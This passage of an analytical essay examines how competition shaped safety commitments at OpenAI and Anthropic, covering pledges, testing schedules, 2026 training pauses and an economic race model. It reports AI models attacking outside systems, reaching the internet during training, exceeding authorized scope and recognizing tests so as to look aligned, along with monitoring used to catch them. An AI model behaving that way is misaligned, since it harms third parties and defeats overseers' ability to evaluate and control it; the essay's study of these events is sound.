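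A promise like this could make a race much safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, NovaMind cuts safety only because Chronos might overtake it, so it could choose complete safety if Chronos were certain to step aside. But the safer NovaMind became, the more Chronos would gain by breaking its promise. OpenAI would face the same temptation, and under the Charter only OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to AGI.

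The trigger also works badly when several companies are close together, which is when developers in the model cut safety most. Researchers at the AI Futures Project now put the chance of a demanding form of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. Even if the chance were 65% and three leading companies shared it equally, each would have only about 22%, and none would have to step aside.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns as ways of aligning its incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, left the clause out of *Our principles*. He wrote instead that he expected periods when the company would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This covers a case that the Charter misses, in which several close competitors all need to stop,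 but it does not commit OpenAI to any specific action.

Euronews (2026) may have gone too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and Altman had not announced that he was withdrawing the clause. But he gave no reason for omitting the clause from the new principles, although he promised in them to be transparent about when, how and why they change.

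Competition could easily explain it, since a company with a huge business would lose far more by stepping aside than the research laboratory of 2018 would have. Altman has given a different argument for staying in the race. According to Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people "do crazy things", and argued that the answer was to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. On that view, helping the leader to finish would concentrate power. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing, and no public evidence shows whether competition or concern about concentrated power mattered more.

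### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike, whose analysis of alignment taxes appears earlier. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

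The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 and moved its members to other work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team all said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it far less in the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

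It is harder to establish whether the company broke its promise, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources described three possible readings. The table applies them to a hypothetical company that has 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples that amount every year. The pledge is 20% of the first year's amount, or 20 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of that year's computing power: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
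|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 units in total, nearly all in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing during the one year it existed without breaking the pledge. The company had also said the computing power was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count other teams' work toward the pledge. The four-year period does not end until July 2027. Even the most generous reading allows alignment's share to shrink quickly, because "secured to date" limits the pledge to a portion of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023.

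These ambiguities do little to weaken the broader complaint against OpenAI. Its leaders had called the problem critical to their mission, then turned down requests from the team they had created to solve it. The team published a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that lost its budget disputes may not be neutral, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing its figures.

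Leike's explanation fits the neglect argument closely. Chips were scarce, products could use all of them, and no customer was paying for research on how to control systems that did not yet exist. But internal politics also mattered. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win it more chips. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

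Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also disagreed with the team about research priorities. In their reply to Leike, they put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. A company under no competitive pressure might have made the same choice, but it would have had less reason to promise a fifth of its computing power and then refuse requests for far less.

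### From six months of testing to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to look for dangers in its new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the shorter schedule possible. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

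Better tools are a reasonable part of the explanation. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. OpenAI had also begun to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with this "faster cadence" and said experts would continue to examine models in depth.

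Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. An expert looking for a new way around a model's safeguards needs time to try things, and a faster computer does not shorten that search proportionally. The changes in smaller updates also add up. If six updates replace one large release and testers get a week for each, they spend six weeks examining the same total improvement that once got six months.

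OpenAI could also have kept the longer schedule and used automation to test more. Cost and competition more easily explain its choice to release sooner. Even a company without rivals loses sales while a finished model waits, and competitors' progress also makes the model out of date. If time horizons double every four months, a competitor's newest model could handle tasks nearly three times as long at the end of a six-month test as at the start. This seems the clearest case in the record of competition reducing the time for safety work, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much danger the shorter tests missed.

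### Matching a less careful rival

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks.

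OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

The clause has a sensible justification when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking them on OpenAI's model prevents little harm and inconveniences honest customers. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment. If a rival's system escapes its developer's control, a similar escape by OpenAI's system would be no less dangerous and would make the situation worse.

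The last condition also sets a standard that depends on rivals' safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's stand at 8. If a rival releases a system at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5, and if another releases one at 2, it could drop to 3. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would also judge whether that condition is met. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject, with oversight from a board committee.

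OpenAI explicitly reserved the right to change its rules in response to a rival's behavior, though it seems not to have publicly announced any such change. The same revision kept a rule that later slowed OpenAI down. The rule requires adequate safeguards both during development and before release for a model with "Critical" capability, meaning that it could open up new ways of causing severe harm.

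### Stopping work in 2026

That rule became important on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next flagship model. The attack on Hugging Face by another OpenAI model had come to light three weeks earlier.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported restarting that run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

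A second halt followed a security failure on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that training and evaluation resumed on 1 October without internet access.

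| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason OpenAI gave or the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, then restored them case by case | The Hugging Face attack |
| Reported 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release | Securing research systems and extending monitoring |
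| Until 28 August | Held back the largest planned run | More evidence of alignment, and stricter security rules |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating the most capable models | A model got limited internet access during training |
| Reported 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |

The pauses set OpenAI back. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it described "a real competitive cost" from the September pause in *People must remain in control of the future*. As a rough estimate, if all progress stopped during the two-week pause and the 11-day one, the company lost 25 days. At one doubling every four months, that would leave its time horizon about 13% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The real loss could be smaller, because other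 work continued, or larger, because some research stayed suspended for longer.

OpenAI estimates that for every 100 units of computing power its monitored models use, it uses another 20 to check what they do. This extra computing is less likely to drive customers away than the loss of performance that worried Leike, because much of the monitoring takes place during research, where customers do not see it.

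### Why it stopped

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was responding to failures it could no longer overlook, as Shah predicted developers would. Before July the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and other runs with tools unmonitored. It then extended monitoring, and according to The Insider, OpenAI says a monitor detected the September incident. That would be an improvement on July, when the company was slow to discover the attack.

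The September failure also shows the limits of learning from mistakes, because a configuration error let a model reach the internet after OpenAI had announced stronger barriers to prevent this. Competition may have encouraged the company to resume before it had found every such error, but engineers also make these errors without time pressure.

Outside pressure probably contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its new measures were simply a reaction to the attack and presented them as part of a broader tightening as models improve. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reports that American lawmakers were by then stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. California did not sue the company until November, so the lawsuit cannot explain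 the summer's pauses, though fear of being sued might explain them.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. Few companies would buy protection from a supplier that could not contain its own agents. Customers outside security also don't want a model that goes beyond what they have authorized. Some of this alignment work therefore makes the product better too.

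The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is still the strongest evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is an alignment failure, and OpenAI gave up a planned release because of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards. The sacrifice was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and work on successors continued. By November OpenAI was publishing training measurements for GPT-6.2 and a further internal model, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

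The failure also gives reason to doubt the tests that developers rely on when deciding whether to proceed. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult task would try to attack surrounding systems instead of doing it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But Astra can sometimes recognize when it is being tested, which makes its score of zero weaker evidence of alignment than it appears. Within a month, OpenAI was withholding the next version because that model had exceeded its authority.

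None of this refutes the neglect argument, which allows that competitors do some safety work. OpenAI might have paused for longer if it had known that its rivals would pause too. In November, it complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. The events of 2026 do rule out a cruder version of the argument, in which no developer ever accepts a delay unless its rivals do too.

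### What outsiders cannot verify

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much the pauses delayed the company. It has not given the original start date of its largest run, so the public does not know how long the hold lasted or whether the run would have been ready to start earlier. A two-week pause delays the company much more if every researcher is waiting than if the engineers needed the time anyway.

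Claims about computing power have the same weakness in 2026 as they had in 2023. OpenAI has reportedly shifted 5–10% of its computing resources to safety, a smaller percentage than the Superalignment pledge but possibly far more computing power. If the company's total tripled every year from mid-2023, 5% of the total in mid-2026 would exceed all the computing power OpenAI had when it made the pledge. But the figure does not show what the computing power is for. If monitored models used 40% of the total, monitoring them would take another 8%, and the reported shift could include little or no new research on how to align more capable systems.

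OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model has crossed its danger thresholds. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the threshold for AI that improves AI because OpenAI has not defined the improvement measurably. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the company reported no outside evaluators when it released GPT-5.5. The Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the progress measurements OpenAI published in November come from internal code and that outsiders cannot check them.

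OpenAI has still become more open. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who praised the company for publishing an "absolutely incredible amount of data". Some of that data also helps competitors judge how far ahead OpenAI is. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It admitted that it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

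In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has had 80 incidents amounting to a "loss of control", and that its culture puts growth ahead of safety. With access to training data, monitoring systems and staff, the evaluators could provide evidence about the incidents that does not come from either side of the lawsuit. They have not been assigned to audit how OpenAI divides its computing power between safety and other work.

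## Anthropic: the pledge to pause, its withdrawal and the delays of 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, believing that a careful company could do more for safety by competing at the frontier than by staying out. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer who stopped alone might make the world less safe. It still delayed its next model that autumn.

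### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that many developers can build powerful AI, so much depends on how they build it. Anthropic therefore hopes to start a "race to the top". It adopts a safer practice, shows that the practice is practical for a leading company, and expects competition for staff and customers to make rivals copy it. Mowshowitz quotes an example from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay Amodei published on 30 November 2026. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that recruits may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

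Safety policies did spread to other developers. When Anthropic (2026) announced its 2026 policy, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, count 11 companies that have followed. Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, because the British government was calling for such policies at about the same time, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. A framework is also easier to copy than the safeguards it describes, though some companies have added filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's.

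Competing at the frontier also gives every other developer one more rival to beat. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt safer practices, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With public capabilities, μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 32%. To bring it back to 23%, the third team's example would have to let every team reach about 36% of full safety without slowing down, perhaps because customers came to insist on it. An extra team adds less risk when there are already several, and a sixth raises the chance from 45% to 50%. Amodei's argument is therefore more convincing if several other companies would have reached the frontier without Anthropic.

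### What Anthropic pledged in 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The levels are loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, and each requires stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no real threat of catastrophe. A model reaches ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs that it could copy itself without human help. The policy required Anthropic to be able to stop criminals from stealing such a model before training it.

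Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards were not ready for the next level. It planned to test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to set the warning line at a sixth of the amount at which a model would become dangerous. If danger began at 600 units, the warning line would be at 100. A model tested at 99 units would be tested again at 396, early enough for Anthropic to stop before 600.

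If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

The second version of the policy, in October 2024, had a wider exception, set out in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In the main text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

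### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

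| Version | When Anthropic would pause | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Its safeguards are not ready for the next level | Pause anyway, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2024 and 2025 | Its safeguards are not ready for the next level | May lower its own safeguards while pressing the government to act |
| February 2026 | It cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it either has a significant lead or has only careful rivals | No promise to pause unless it has a significant lead |

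The new policy therefore contains no promise to pause in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that most concerns proponents of the neglect argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and Anthropic has in effect adopted that limit as a rule. If it had a five-month lead and needed eight months to finish its safeguards, it could stop waiting long before they were ready.

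Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it. Any developer that believes it is safer than its rivals can make the same argument, and if all the leading companies do, none of them pauses.

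Anthropic also had practical reasons. It doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Tests had also proved less conclusive than it expected. By 2025 its models had enough biological knowledge that Anthropic could no longer show the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Pausing on such evidence might not persuade other developers to do the same.

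Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewriting of the policy. Speaking for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the change mainly as correcting a bad design. Anthropic's leaders thought their models could well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security by then without stopping development, potentially for years. Williams and Freund explain that the company therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. In this way, a pledge to stop can make a company's risk assessments less honest.

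Karnofsky also writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. But he allows that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be sure the rest of the field would slow down too, which he considers implausible. His view therefore depends partly on the fourth premise of the neglect argument, that no binding agreement holds rivals back.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

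In his post, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic responds that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and objects that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. When someone else calls the change a broken promise, Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Another commenter complains that few people had mentioned the money Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain from Anthropic's stock market listing, in Karnofsky's case through his wife.

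Williams and Freund are less worried about the withdrawal of the pledge than they were at first. They never thought a pause was likely, and they think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not follow. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own promises in response. They also think Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals without giving up much.

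The withdrawal is unusually direct evidence of how competition affects safety promises, because Anthropic now cites its rivals' behavior as a reason for the change after earlier rejecting it as an excuse. It does not show that Anthropic did less safety work in 2026 than before. The company kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and changed only what it had promised for more dangerous models.

### Testing the replacement for the pledge

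Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is continuing. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and has major redactions, but Anthropic invited METR to review part of the first report as a trial.

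In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May 2026, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides the staff survey's weaknesses described earlier, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possible danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

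METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, so the review seems to have had some effect. But METR later compared Anthropic's August report with internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat reports. METR had told Anthropic three months earlier that it was overlooking this danger. There is no evidence that competition caused either weakness. Both matter because outsiders must now rely on these reports to learn that Anthropic is continuing despite a serious risk, whereas the old policy required it to stop.

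### What Anthropic held back in 2026

In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer who is critical of Anthropic. If time horizons double every four months, a rival's would have doubled during the delay.

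Holding Mythos back from the public cost Anthropic sales, but the company could still use the model in its own research. If forecasters are right that AI increasingly speeds up AI development, internal use may be worth more to a company than a few months of sales. Anthropic also had selfish reasons for caution, because it considered the model too dangerous for the public and risked lawsuits and lost customers if someone used it in a serious attack. The delay is therefore evidence against the claim that a leader always releases as soon as it can, but weaker evidence that Anthropic slowed its progress toward more capable models.

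On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to development itself, moving the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. OpenAI's pauses followed failures, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

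Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. In that time, a rival that kept going at the recent pace would lengthen its models' time horizon by about 30%. But the delay applies only to the new base model, so Anthropic could keep improving its existing ones.

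Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. In the neglect argument, competition moves people and computing power away from such work.

Some of Anthropic's new work also benefits its business. The company has built restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and better security makes it harder for competitors to steal its models and methods. Even a company with no interest in alignment would want this protection. Work on reducing misaligned behavior in training, and on checking whether new algorithms make models harder to monitor, is better evidence that Anthropic is paying for safety that customers do not see.

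Anthropic also set itself a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work immediately. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The rule would probably slow research only slightly. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the last and is replaced after ten weeks, going without it for the first two weeks would reduce the research done over those ten weeks by just under 2%. If each model sped up research by much more, the loss would be larger, but the temptation to describe capability work as safety work would also grow.

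### The dates and the stock market

Tech Trenches doubts that these delays were much of a sacrifice, noting that they came close in time to product launches and the company's listing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Its prospectus discloses a delay to pretraining |
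| 9 November | It releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Its shares start trading on Nasdaq |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay to January and the 14-day rule |

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that it had delayed pretraining its next base model "for more than a month" to better protect the model's weights from theft. The company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as part of a program to make AI development safer.

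The two descriptions are compatible, since slowing down can be good for safety and bad for shareholders. Tech Trenches accepts that the prospectus is the better evidence that Anthropic delayed something, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. The prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay at least five weeks before the essay, so Amodei did not invent it for the announcement. But Anthropic gave alignment as a purpose only later, at least in the passages that Tech Trenches quotes.

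The closeness of the dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Between 22 September and 30 November, Anthropic had two product launches, a public filing and a stock market listing, so no day in that period was more than 17 days from one of them. Almost any safety announcement would have seemed suspiciously timed. The roughly 7% rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November is also inconclusive, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

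Tech Trenches makes the more serious objection that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed, and which research the 14-day rule covers. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

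Competition may also have been weaker than usual that autumn. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so Anthropic risked less by waiting. If so, Anthropic's delay would be consistent with the rule in version 3.0, under which a company with a lead uses part of it for safety. It would be weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

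### Telling restraint from convenience

Some of the missing facts are in Anthropic's records. The delay set Anthropic back if its chips and training data were ready in November, but hardly at all if either would not have been ready until January. Anthropic also gave up more if it used the chips for alignment experiments in the meantime than if it used them to improve existing Claude models or serve more customers. Records of which projects used each new model in its first 14 days would show whether researchers followed the rule.

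An evaluator with access to these records could check them without publishing commercial secrets. Anthropic has agreed to host evaluators with employee-like access, though Mowshowitz reports that it has so far provided less access than it promised.

Whether Anthropic starts training in January will be better evidence of its restraint if it has written down beforehand what its security and alignment work must achieve. If it missed that date because the work was unfinished, that would be good evidence of restraint. If it started on time without meeting the requirements, or after relaxing them, that would suggest the delay had more to do with convenience than with safety. The hardest test would be a rival releasing a much stronger model while the safety work was still incomplete, because Anthropic no longer promises to wait.

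## The attempted joint slowdown of 2026: what a model predicts and what rivals did

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said they supported him. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls, but the accord does not limit how fast they can develop AI. An economic model published in November helps explain why companies might accept audits but not such a limit.

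### A takeoff with three competing developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, covers the takeoff period, from the first automated coder to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. In its model, three developers each have computing power that doubles every six months. At full speed, each developer uses 50% of its computing power for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

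Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

speed of progress = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is the developer's computing power and *x* is the share it gives to capability research. The productivity of that research, φ(*F*), grows tenfold during the takeoff because better models help more with the research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed.

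The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, if none has occurred yet:

monthly hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. This danger builds up every month, however slowly the developer moves. The second term is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts both dangers to 36% of what they would have been.

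Delay makes each later step safer, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. If safety research produced no new knowledge, slowing down would only add to the risk.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stood to gain. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize worth half the industry's total value, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

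### What a month of delay costs

Suppose one developer considers arriving a month later. It would lose about 2.75% of its expected payoff, 0.25% because the reward comes later and 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. In return it makes a catastrophe less likely, but only a third of the danger comes from its own systems. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the same delay by all three would lower the total hazard over the takeoff by at least three times 0.0275, or 0.0825. In general the threshold is

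*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ sets how much a head start improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of industry value (0.5).

If all three delay together, nobody's odds change, and each loses only 0.25% from a month's delay. Their combined payoff is highest if they slow down until a further month would lower the total hazard by just 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower. Gan uses "common rule" to mean a research share that binds every developer, and he chooses the rule that maximizes their combined payoff. The calculation excludes customers and the other people a catastrophe would harm.

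| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
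| Best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The prize alone would not make developers race at full speed. If each developer still competed for the prize but fully counted the danger its own research adds, it would use only 3.1% of its computing power for capability research, and the risk would be 33%. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

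In Gan's model, making every developer devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because safer development encourages them to raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. If they had kept it at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%, judging from Gan's figures for more productive safety research. Combining the safety requirement with a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%. But developers that devote 25% to safety and 75% to capability have no computing power left to serve customers. Gan leaves sales out of their payoffs, so he probably overstates how much real companies would speed up.

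One developer's restraint also reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one developer alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, it nearly drops out of the contest, and the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%. This reduction is only 27% as large as the one from requiring all three to make the same cut.

One other way to end the race in the model is for developers to publish every finding about capability immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or hold some findings back, and foreign competitors would benefit from the findings too.

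### How far to trust the numbers

The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also chose κ so that racing developers would use half their computing power for capability research, which means the model does not explain that share. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%, but the gain is much smaller.

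For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share the best choice for racing developers. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's published medians for this period range from nine to 18 months. The fit also fails if the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%, although a forecast that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Developers in the model still race where the fit fails. With κ kept at 0.075 and a nine-month takeoff, they use 95% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk is 77%.

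The common rule is also more extreme than its name suggests, because at 0.06% developers nearly stop capability research and rely on better hardware instead. Computing power that doubles every six months grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, and investors might not pay for the chips if companies were barely allowed to use them to build better models. The version that adds at most a year is closer to what a government might impose, and it still leaves a 47% risk.

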